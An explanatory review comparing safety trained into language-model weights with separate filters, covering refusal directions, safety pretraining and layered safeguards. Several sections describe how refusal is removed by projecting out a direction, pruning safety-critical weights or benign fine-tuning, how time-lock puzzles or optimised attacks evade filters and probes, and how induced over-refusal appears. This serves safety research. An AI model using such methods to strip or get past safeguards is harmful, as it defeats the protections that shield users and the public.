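# Training safety into a language model's features and attention versus adding a separate safety filter

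## How safety is trained in, filtered on and lost

A large language model continues text one fragment at a time, following patterns it has learned from an enormous body of writing. Some of that writing is dangerous or abusive, and a model that has had only its first training often continues a harmful prompt as fluently as a harmless one. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Before any safety tuning, the model complied with 44% of the unsafe prompts they gave it.

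Developers can make a language model safer in two broad ways. They can train the model so that its own weights produce a refusal (integrated safety training), or they can add a separate classifier or rule that checks the model's inputs or outputs (a bolt-on safety layer). *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) divides the research the same way. Developers increasingly combine the two, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. The dispute is mostly about how well safety trained into the weights survives later changes to the model, and how much ordinary ability the model loses when that safety fails.

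### From text to features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer's step roughly like this:

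h(new) = h(old) + attention(h(old)) + MLP(h(old) + attention(h(old)))

Here h is the residual stream, and attention and MLP are the two halves of the layer. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final stream equals its starting value plus the sum of what each component added. Researchers can therefore ask how much one component contributed to a refusal, and what happens without it.

Attention moves information between tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the example of "bank", which could mean a financial institution until "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby. Attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer, bring in that context. Each head computes a query from the current token, representing the kind of information that would help at that point, and keys from the earlier tokens, representing the kind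 of information each one offers. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets. The weights sum to one, and the head adds the weighted average of the tokens' contents to the current token's stream.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately. It combines the information the heads have brought in and adds associations stored in the weights, such as which city a famous bridge is in. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

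Individual numbers in the stream rarely mean anything on their own, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the model's internal activity, most simply a direction, that predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. The causal requirement excludes structures that only correlate with the concept. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment on a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When the experimenters fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

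A safety direction is a direction in the residual stream along which activity differs between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes one by taking the difference between the average activity on prompts that call for a refusal and the average on benign prompts. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal may be neither unique nor complete, since refusal may also depend on undiscovered structures in other layers.

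Models seem to represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, a hypothesis called superposition. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of directions at nearly right angles to one another, but these directions still overlap slightly. If two features lie 85 degrees apart, activating one at strength 1 also registers at about 0.09 on the other. Removing a safety direction can therefore also remove a small part of something useful.

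### Pretraining and post-training

A model acquires most of its features in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow or refuse instructions.

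Post-training supplies those habits, and it is shorter and uses far less data than pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on sample answers, which include refusals when the aim is safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards the model for the kind of answers human raters prefer, and for safety the raters give lower ratings to answers that comply with harmful requests.

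### One request, two systems

Suppose a user asks for an email that imitates a neighbour's bank and gets her to type in her password.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes the usual arrangement of separate filters, in which one checks the prompt before it reaches the main model and another checks the response before it reaches the user. If the prompt filter classifies the request as fraud, the system can return a stock refusal without running the main model. If the user presents the request as a scene from a novel and it gets through, the main model, which has no safety training in the pure version of this design, writes the email. The response filter can still block the email before the user receives it. Both filters work only with text and have no access to the main model's internal computation.

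A system whose weights carry the safety has no gate. The request goes straight into the model. In a simplified picture, attention heads carry information from "bank", "imitates" and "password" forward to the end of the request, and the MLPs combine it into something like a feature for fraud. The activity shifts along the safety direction, and the opening words of a refusal become more probable than the opening words of an email. The refusal then comes out token by token, by the same process as any other answer. A disguise can work here as well: if the novel keeps the activity from shifting far enough, the email comes out, and no later check exists to catch it. (That gap is the main complaint in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026), where the output is a physical movement.)

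Some designs fall between training safety in and adding a separate filter. Khatri and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the final-layer activity of LLaMA-3.1-8B and left the model unchanged. On three collections of safety data, the probe reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of harmful items caught). The 99% deserves some caution because the researchers used only the plainly worded prompts from that collection and set the disguised ones aside. Still, the result suggests that a model's internal activity can separate harmful from harmless requests quite well. A model can carry this information and still comply with a harmful request, so refusal requires either a probe that can block requests or further training that links the information to refusing.

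### What integrated safety training changes

Three different things go by the name of building safety in, and it is easy to run them together.

A developer can train safety into a model by changing only the training text. Maini and colleagues rewrote risky web pages as explanatory material, turned the worst pages into dialogues in which one speaker politely refuses, and recast those refusals as moral lessons. The model still learned from all of this text by predicting the next token.

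The developer can also change the loss function, which computes the number that training is meant to reduce. In ordinary pretraining, the loss at each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 (using natural logarithms). Better prediction lowers this loss in the same way whether the text is a poisoner's manual or a refusal. Preference optimisation uses a loss computed on pairs of answers, and reducing it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

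Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use yet another loss in *Can Native Safety Travel?*. A model with safety pretraining acts as the teacher, and a standard model is the student. The student generates text, and the loss measures the gap between its predictions and the teacher's at each token. The safety material behind the prompts comes from Maini's team, whose own loss is completely different.

The remaining option is to constrain heads, neurons or features during training. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) note that safety can depend on very few neurons. During fine-tuning, they gradually remove the neurons that safety depends on most and use preference optimisation to rebuild safe behaviour in the rest of the network. Across four models, they report attack success rates up to 90% lower, though reductions that large hold only for some attacks. Their method combines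 a constraint with a changed loss, and such combinations are common. For instance, a penalty on internal activity is added to the loss but constrains features.

Ordinary post-training also changes the model's weights rather than adding a separate filter. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes it as replacing the parameters θ with new parameters θ′, which produce all later answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists learning from human feedback and the filtering of training data among safeguards "baked into the model parameters". So when advocates of safety pretraining object to safety that comes afterwards, they usually mean late training that, in their view, changed little, rather than a separate filter. Shang and colleagues argue that post-training, with its small dataset and limited optimisation, often changes the weights only modestly, and that the model may learn safe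 behaviour at the surface without much change to its underlying representations.

Developers know at what stage of training they added safety data, but how deeply the model learned safety is harder to determine. Researchers mostly infer depth from what survives later changes, which can make the argument circular. For example, Shang and colleagues define "native safety" as safety that a model acquires in pretraining and that also resists later fine-tuning. By that definition, a model whose pretrained safety wore off never had native safety. Researchers therefore need to test whether early training produces lasting safety.

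### Ways of losing it, and how to measure the loss

Those tests change the model in three ways. The most ordinary is fine-tuning, or further training. Harmful fine-tuning includes examples of compliance with harmful requests, so a loss of safety is unsurprising. Several studies have found that benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless data such as school mathematics, weakens safety too. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives two possible explanations, that safety from post-training is brittle to begin with or that the original model resists alignment.

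Projecting out means subtracting the component of the model's internal activity that lies along a chosen direction. Pruning sets chosen weights, neurons, heads or layers to zero, or removes them. Safety that survives one of these changes may not survive another. For example, safety that many heads share might withstand the loss of any few of them but still depend on a single direction to which they all contribute.

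All three changes require access to the model's internals or at least a way to train it further, so they matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A filter doesn't help there, because whoever runs the model can leave it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer also cannot recall such a model after release.

The main measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests that the model complies with, so lower is safer. Shang and colleagues average the ASR over four public sets of harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning, and use the increase to measure how durable the model's safety is. The starting ASR also matters, because a model that goes from 30% to 32% shows only a small increase but was already unsafe before fine-tuning.

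Researchers also need to measure ordinary ability alongside ASR, because a model can score 0% by refusing everything or by being so damaged that it produces gibberish. They can detect the damage by measuring utility, the model's score on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning or mathematics, and the excessive caution by measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Maini and colleagues measured over-refusal with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, counting partial as well as full refusals.

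Interference is the loss of ordinary ability when someone removes safety components, or when safety is trained in. If pruning a set of heads takes a model's mathematics score from 60% to 52%, the interference is eight points. (Interpretability researchers also use the word for the overlap between neighbouring features, which is one possible cause of such losses.)

A low ASR at one point is a poor guide to a model's ASR after further training. Maini and colleagues gave the same kind of safety tuning to an ordinary model and to models with safety pretraining. All of them then had an ASR near zero, a result the researchers call "misleading". They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. The ordinary model's ASR rose to 38.8%, compared with about 8% for the model with the full set of pretraining measures.

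The earlier test could not have distinguished these models because it scored only their answers, and models with very different weights can give the same refusals. The later test is also limited, because it used only small models and one harmless dataset. A model that stays safe after fine-tuning on school mathematics may still become unsafe after harmful fine-tuning or the removal of a few neurons.

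## The arguments for building safety in and for keeping it separate

Safety trained into the weights can weaken, but a separate filter is even easier to remove. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the user of an open-weight model can modify or bypass any component of the surrounding system. Leaving out a filter requires no retraining and does not reduce the model's ability. For open-weight models, this is close to a decisive argument against relying on a filter alone.

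The argument that users can remove a separate filter is much weaker for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers. Its users can't remove the filter or the training, so training safety into the model needs a different justification.

### What a filter cannot see or erase

One possible argument for building safety in is that the defender could use the model's internal activity, which an outsider who can only send prompts cannot observe. Khatri and colleagues argue that a filter limited to text gives the defender no informational advantage over an attacker, who needs only text to push that activity towards a harmful answer.

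Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters outside a model's architecture and weights cannot deliver safety. Their first theorem covers prompts. A useful prompt filter has to use less computing than the main model, because a filter as powerful as the model could be used as the model and would then have to be made safe itself. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic message that is quick to lock but takes a set amount of computing to open. A model with enough computing can open the puzzle and follow the instruction, while a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Their second theorem covers outputs. For any model, there is a modified model and a standard of harm under which no efficient filter can identify the harmful answers, even if it has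 more computing than the model.

The proofs don't fully support that conclusion. The theorems show that unfilterable models exist, given standard cryptographic assumptions, but Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct behave in a contrived way. They reply, fairly, that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real attacks. Still, a filter that fails on specially built models may stop most harmful requests to an ordinary model. The theorems also don't show that training safety into the weights would succeed where the filter fails.

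Maini and colleagues make a different argument, which they summarize as "alignment is *not* unlearning". Attacks on models with ordinary post-training suggest to them that this training reduces harmful output only superficially. Research on unlearning (attempts to make a model forget something) suggests that a model rarely loses what it has absorbed. They therefore want to intervene before the model absorbs harmful material.

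Their argument is aimed at late training, but it also applies to filters, because a filter leaves everything the model knows in place. Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. Filters only suppress capabilities, and training on sample refusals or human preferences mostly does the same. Controlling the training data could remove them, but a model may still rebuild a dangerous method from harmless facts, and the virology needed to design a vaccine is also useful for making a pathogen. Maini and colleagues deliberately keep much of the risky information by rewriting it in a safer context, although their slogan better supports deleting hazardous text than rewriting it.

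### What training cannot guarantee

The case for a separate safety filter is clearest with robots. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* acknowledges that training improves a model's typical behaviour, but argues that it creates no "non-bypassable runtime boundary" between the model's decision and the physical movement. The paper proposes a guardrail that checks every plan and command before the robot carries it out.

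In this dispute, "bypass" can mean that the model or a person talking to it gets around the guardrail, or that an owner with full control of the robot's software does. A manufacturer can prevent the first kind by wiring the robot so that no command from the model reaches the motors unchecked, but that doesn't stop the owner. The argument from removability and the argument for a runtime boundary can both be right, because the first concerns the owner and the second concerns the model and its ordinary users.

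Separation also makes safety easier to audit. An engineer can test a filter on its own and replace it when a new hazard appears, without changing the main model. Safety in the weights is harder to change. Siddiqui and colleagues note that if an unwanted capability survives careful selection of the training data, the developer faces an expensive retraining. One filter can also serve several models. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, put one guardrail around three language models of different sizes without using their weights or training data.

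An audit of a filter covers only what the filter checks. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) observes that moderation classifiers are easy to update but depend on fixed categories and a finite set of labelled examples, so they can miss subtle harms or harms in other languages. Similarly, a robot's collision filter cannot tell when handing someone a knife is dangerous. Recognising that danger takes broad understanding, which the main model has and a small, easily tested filter lacks.

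Siddiqui and colleagues also argue for separation because alignment and capability control have different goals. They use "alignment" to mean making a model follow human intentions and values, which depends on context. An explanation that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context, such as a ban on detailed guidance for making a human pathogen more lethal. The researchers argue that developers should pursue such limits as a separate goal instead of hoping that alignment will produce them.

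Siddiqui and colleagues argue that a model needs a hard backstop for when alignment fails. One objection is that a perfectly aligned model would hold back without a separate limit, but they reply that attackers exploit a model's sensitivity to context. Critics also say that dangerous knowledge is too entangled with useful knowledge to remove. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that making dangerous knowledge harder to extract would still stop most attackers, who have limited resources.

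Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to pursue capability control through training data, later training and the surrounding system, so their paper is not an argument for filters in particular. Capability control can be a separate goal without needing its own component. For open-weight models, they consider control of the training data the most robust defence, and they cite Maini's team as an example. They favour outside controls most for agents that use sensitive tools such as bank accounts, where a fixed rule can sometimes guarantee that the agent never makes a certain kind of transaction. A filter that is itself a trained classifier cannot give that guarantee, because it makes errors, just as the model it protects does.

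### Safety filters in control engineering

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), methods for verifying new kinds of controller have arrived years or decades after the controllers. A safety filter lets engineers use a controller before they can verify it. The filter sits between the controller and the machine and intervenes when the machine is about to leave safe conditions.

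Such a filter has three parts: a monitor that judges whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a rule for switching between them. Pandya and colleagues adapt the standard mathematics to language models. They begin with a margin ℓ, which measures the distance to failure and turns negative when failure occurs. For a shopping agent with a spending limit, ℓ is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation s is then

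V(s) = max over policies of [ min over future times t of ℓ(s_t) ]

V is the largest, across all possible policies, of the smallest margin that would ever occur under each. The agent can stay safe if V is zero or more, but will eventually fail whatever it does if V is negative. The monitor estimates the same quantity, called Q, for a proposed action. The agent carries out the action if Q is positive and otherwise uses the fallback.

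A Simplex filter hands control to a backup controller, while an active set invariance filter adjusts the original command to keep it within the safety constraints. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), switching controllers safely requires a region from which the backup can recover, enough time for sensing and switching, and rules for returning control without repeatedly switching back and forth.

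The usual chatbot filter is a simple member of this family, with a classifier as its monitor and a refusal as its fallback. Refusing usually works for text because nothing gets worse while the system declines to answer. But an agent that refuses to steer a moving car may hit an obstacle.

Pandya and colleagues tested this in simulated driving. One filter stopped the simulation whenever its monitor detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended runs before a crash, and the cars reached their goal no more often than without it. Adding a recovery policy helped little because the monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, so its warnings often came too late for any recovery. A guardrail trained on eventual outcomes did better. When it drove the car itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version with access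 to the simulator's exact state. But it recognised only 56% of the unsafe actions because it overestimated how often the fallback could rescue the car.

Language-model filters so far have the same layout as control-engineering filters but lack most of their proofs. Those proofs depend on a precise definition of failure and a good model of how the world responds to each action. A car's distance from a wall is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far an email is from fraud. Ramnauth and colleagues, who used a second model to supervise conversations in autism therapy and in schools, say that their system cannot give absolute formal guarantees, partly because social norms are hard to turn into testable criteria.

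### When both layers miss the same request

If each design has such gaps, a developer might use both. Combining them helps less if they tend to fail on the same requests.

Suppose a trained model wrongly complies with 100 of 1,000 harmful requests (10%), and a separate filter misses 50 (5%). A harmful request gets through only when both fail. If their errors are independent, the filter misses 5% of the 100 requests the model answers, so five get through, or 0.5% of the total. If their errors overlap as much as possible, all 50 requests the filter misses are among those 100, so 5% of the total get through. The model's safety training then adds nothing, because the filter alone would also miss 5%.

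Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the two kinds of error, the joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For miss rates of 10% and 5%, the square root is about 0.065, so a correlation of only 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 0.5% to about 2.5%, five times as high. The joint rate reaches its maximum of 5% at a correlation of about 0.69 (the correlation cannot reach 1 when the two miss rates differ).

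Whether safety layers fail independently matters more as layers are added. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques are useless. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques theoretically and tentatively conclude that many of their failure modes are shared.

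Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap for filters that check the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. Independence would predict a joint miss rate of 1.1%, but together they missed 5.2%. Pairing one of these judges with a set of fixed rules gave a very different result. The rules were worse than the judge on their own, missing 13.4%, yet the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. (These figures count an action as caught if the filter sent it to a human for review.)

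A weaker filter can therefore be the better addition if it works differently. Conversely, extra rules for cloud services made the rule set more accurate on its own but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. These results come from fixed collections of actions, with no attacker adapting to the filters. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Yang also could not tell how much of the judges' overlap came from a shared way of working and how much from the difficulty of some cases. Estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

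### A filter built from the model's own features

The visibility argument favors a filter that reads the model's internal activity, like the probe that Khatri and colleagues trained. The independence argument counts against such a filter. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* says that a guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it watches, and as little training data as possible. It also acknowledges that this is hard to achieve when the guardrail is itself a large pretrained model, because such models often learn from the same data.

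A probe shares the main model's internal features as well as its data, so whether their errors coincide depends on why the model complied. Sometimes the features don't represent the request as harmful, which leaves the probe nothing to detect. At other times they do, but the model answers anyway, and the probe can catch what the refusal training missed. If 40 of the 100 missed requests in the example are of the first kind and the probe catches the other 60, the joint miss rate is 4%, much nearer to the 5% for coinciding errors than to the 0.5% for independent ones.

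The evidence on real probes is mixed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that probes and outside classifiers seem to pick up complementary signals, so combining them can work better than using either alone. This is a good reason to add a probe to an outside classifier, but it does not show how often a probe fails together with the main model's own refusals, which is the pair in the example. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one probe separated plainly harmful prompts from harmless ones well but stopped none of the prompts that an attack had optimised against it. The attack had moved the model's internal activity into the range the probe classified as harmless.

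A probe also lacks some of the practical advantages of a filter that is fully separate from the model. It depends on one model's features, so a developer who fine-tunes the model may have to retrain and retest the probe, and cannot assume that it will work on another model. Anyone running an open-weight model can still leave the probe out as easily as any other filter.

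## What projection and pruning do to safety and to ability

Safety trained into a model's weights would be much harder to remove than a filter if removing it always damaged something the user wanted to keep. Researchers have tested this by removing refusal from models that had ordinary post-training and checking what else got worse. In most chat models, surprisingly little did when the researchers chose carefully what to remove. Models that reason at length before answering have been damaged more.

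### The cost of overlap

Let h be the residual stream at some token, and let v be a safety direction of length 1. The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. Projecting out v gives

h' = h − (h·v)v

The new stream has no component along v, since h'·v = h·v − h·v = 0, and the components perpendicular to v are unchanged. The projection therefore removes any shift along v that a harmful request would have caused.

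A useful feature may not be at right angles to v, in which case projection shortens it. Suppose the model uses a feature u, also of length 1, in arithmetic, and the overlap between u and v (the dot product u·v) is 0.6. Projection turns u into u − 0.6v, which has a squared length of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The feature loses 36% of its squared length, and its length falls to 0.8. With an overlap of 0.1, it loses only 1% of its squared length and keeps a length of about 0.995. The fraction of squared length lost is the square of the overlap, so projection has little effect on the feature unless the overlap is large.

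Two directions picked at random usually overlap by much less than 0.1. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measured overlaps of about 0 ± 0.02 between random directions and one meaningful direction in Qwen3-4B. Projecting out a direction that overlaps a feature by 0.02 removes 0.04% of the feature's squared length. If projecting out one safety direction badly damages some ability, the two probably overlap more than random directions would.

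Overlap may also cause safety training itself to disturb ability. If training makes the activity extend one extra unit along v, a later layer that reads along u picks up an extra 0.6, whether or not the arithmetic required it. Ability lost in this way is commonly called the "safety tax", a term *InvThink* (2025) uses.

Changing other behaviours can also affect safety. A steering vector is added to the residual stream to change a behaviour, and vectors meant for behaviours other than safety often change a model's ASR too. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. In models with more than 3 billion weights, this typically shrank the unwanted changes in ASR by 15% to 25%, so overlap with that direction caused some of the side effects but left most of them unexplained. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable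 and Reducible* (2026) removed more of the harm by optimising the vectors for safety, but without limits on what the optimisation could change, a Llama model with 8 billion weights refused almost everything.

The arithmetic covers one feature at one point in the model. Later layers don't respond in proportion to their input, and a model may carry the same information along several directions. So the formula shows why removing a feature might harm the model's abilities, but only experiments can measure how much.

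### One direction in thirteen chat models

Most of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. For each model, the researchers found a single direction whose removal sharply reduced those refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers also made the removal permanent by editing the weights, and estimated that this would cost less than five dollars of computing for a model with 70 billion weights.

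The modified models kept several of their abilities. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. Qwen 72B lost 0.7 points on MMLU and gained 0.8 on GSM8K. Scores on ARC, a test of school science, hardly changed for either model. Apart from Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, the modified models scored within the 99% confidence intervals of the originals.

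TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, was the exception. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to what models refuse. That would fit the overlap account, since the direction may carry something the model uses both to refuse requests and to reject false premises. The researchers don't claim to know what the direction means, and suggest it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

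In some models, written instructions could bring back much of the refusal that projection had removed, which also qualifies the claim that one direction carries refusal. Llama-2 models come with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that contains explicit safety guidelines. With that prompt in place, the modified Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of the harmful requests in a second benchmark, compared with 79.9% without it. For Llama-2 70B the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. The Qwen models showed no such gap. The system prompt gives an open-weight model little protection, because whoever runs the model can delete it.

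### The choice of what to remove

A few months earlier, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, pruned two Llama-2 chat models, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They scored each weight for its importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary answers. They measured utility as average accuracy on six tests, on which the unmodified 7B model scored 0.58.

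When they removed the weights that ranked highest for safety, the 7B model stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35. Random guessing on those six tests would score roughly 0.37, so the model had lost practically all the ability they measure. The researchers also treated each weight matrix as a sum of up to 4,096 simple components, called ranks. Removing only the one that scored highest for safety had a similar effect, lowering accuracy to 0.38.

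They then excluded any weights that also ranked high for ordinary answers. Removing the remaining selected weights, less than 3% of the total, pushed the attack success rate (ASR) close to 100% while accuracy stayed above 0.5. One version of the experiment with ranks separated safety from ability even more cleanly. The ASR was 71% in normal use and above 90% under two kinds of attack, while accuracy was 0.58.

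The two selections had these different effects because the model has to understand a request and write grammatical sentences to refuse it, just as it does to answer it. The weights that matter most to refusals therefore include many that matter to everything the model writes. The second selection includes only the weights that refusals need and other answers mostly don't.

The same model's safety can look inseparable from its ability or easy to detach, depending on how a researcher ranks the components. Removing safety with little loss of ability is the stronger evidence about durability. It shows that the safety in that model is not durable, because people who want a model without refusals will use the least damaging method they can find. If a removal does reduce ability, someone else may still find a selection of components that reduces it less.

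A score above 0.5 is a weaker result than it sounds, though. If guessing scores 0.37, a model that falls from 0.58 to 0.50 loses more than a third of its margin over chance. The result with ranks is better evidence that safety can be removed without harming ability.

Wei and colleagues also tried to use their map of safety weights for defence, by freezing the most important ones and fine-tuning the rest of the model on ordinary instructions. With ten training examples, freezing 67% of the weights held the ASR to 23%, compared with 53% without freezing. With 100 examples, the ASR reached 89%, only slightly below the 94% without freezing, so a model can lose its safety even when most of the weights that produced it are unchanged. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning opens new routes around the original mechanism.

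### Telling interference from plain damage

Removing almost any part of a language model can damage it. Wei and colleagues found that pruning just 10% of the weights at random lowered accuracy below 0.5 and also weakened safety. Anyone claiming that safety and ability share components therefore needs to compare the effect of removing those components with the effect of removing random ones, equal in number and size.

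Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Backfires* that removing attention heads linked to refusal reduced refusals significantly more than removing random heads did. That ties the heads to refusal in particular, but it doesn't show whether mathematics depends on them too. They also found that fine-tuning on mathematics changed activity more in the neurons most critical to safety than in a control group. This suggests that safety and mathematics share components, but it doesn't measure how much mathematical ability a model would lose without them.

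The same control works for directions. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) studied a direction connected with abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no answer. Steering models away from it raised the share of harmful responses from 3% or less to 84% in a Llama model, 94% in a Gemma model and 36% in a Qwen model. A random direction of the same strength left the share at 6% or less, so the effect on safety was specific to the abstention direction. On unanswerable questions, however, the random direction also cut the abstention rate, from 100% to between 56% and 95% depending on the model and the test. Without the control, the whole fall in abstention would have been attributed to the abstention direction.

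Coherence needs its own check, since a model that produces gibberish also doesn't refuse. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked the usual phrases of refusal. This measure has a serious weakness where accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing, and they acknowledge that removing the top-ranked weights can leave a model unable to write grammatically. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, counted a removal as successful only if the model no longer refused and its reply was coherent. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing three or five directions instead of one began to damage coherence, and the success score fell, which a count of missing refusals would not have shown.

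A single test of utility is not enough, because it may measure an ability that the removal happened to spare. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) measured MMLU after removing the refusal direction from six models with 8 billion to 32 billion weights. Five of the scores moved by less than a point. The sixth, for Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 74.8%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score by a point or more, so the fall is weak evidence that removal reduced the model's ability. The results are also weak evidence that removal leaves ability intact, because the models could write only four tokens per question, which is enough to pick an answer from a list but far too few to show whether long reasoning still works.

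### More than one way to refuse

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many refusal directions, not just one, in models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights. They trained a direction to control refusal while penalising any change in the model's answers to harmless requests, whereas the older method compared average activity. The trained direction removed refusal about as well as the older kind and did less damage. In Gemma 2 9B, projecting out the older kind lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while projecting out the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the loss on TruthfulQA was 40% smaller on average with the trained direction, so part of the loss that had looked unavoidable in 2024 came from the choice of direction.

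Wollschläger and colleagues also found cone-shaped regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction they sampled affected refusal to some degree. The effect grew less reliable with more dimensions, though it stayed reliable at higher dimensions in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

Having several refusal directions gives a model layers of protection only if each can keep refusal going when the others fail. Wang and colleagues found that a single direction was enough to suppress safety refusals in models of 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and that three methods of choosing it gave different directions that worked about equally well. If removing any one of several directions is enough, an owner who wants the refusals gone has more options, and the model has no extra protection.

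There is also some evidence that refusal has real backups. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for strictly independent directions, meaning that removing one should not change how strongly another appears in the model's activity at any layer. They found several, each with a weaker effect than the usual direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together broke more refusals, with diminishing returns. So refusal in that model uses several mechanisms that partly make up for one another, though together they span only a handful of dimensions in a space of thousands.

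The strict definition was necessary because directions at right angles are not always independent. If v and w are at right angles, projecting out v leaves the component along w unchanged at that point in the model. But the next layer computes something new from the altered stream, and what it adds may have a smaller component along w. In the experiments, projecting out either of two perpendicular refusal directions reduced the component along the other in later layers.

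Weights behave in a similar way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified separate sets of weights for abilities such as refusing a harmful request, recognising harm and explaining it. For any two sets, the shared weights made up less than 3.3% of either set, but pruning one set could still impair another ability. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the researchers could not prune the ability to detect harm without wrecking the model. Recognising a harmful request may depend on general understanding much more than refusing it does, which would explain why refusal can usually be removed with little loss of other abilities.

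*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared directions for eleven kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including requests that lack necessary information and requests beyond a model's abilities. Typical overlaps were 0.4 to 0.6, so by the formula, projecting out one such direction would remove 16% to 36% of the squared length of another. In the experiments, removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals and over-refusal, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety. Removing safety refusals this way therefore also removes part of the model's habit of saying that a question is unclear or that it cannot do something, a loss of usefulness that a test like MMLU would not measure.

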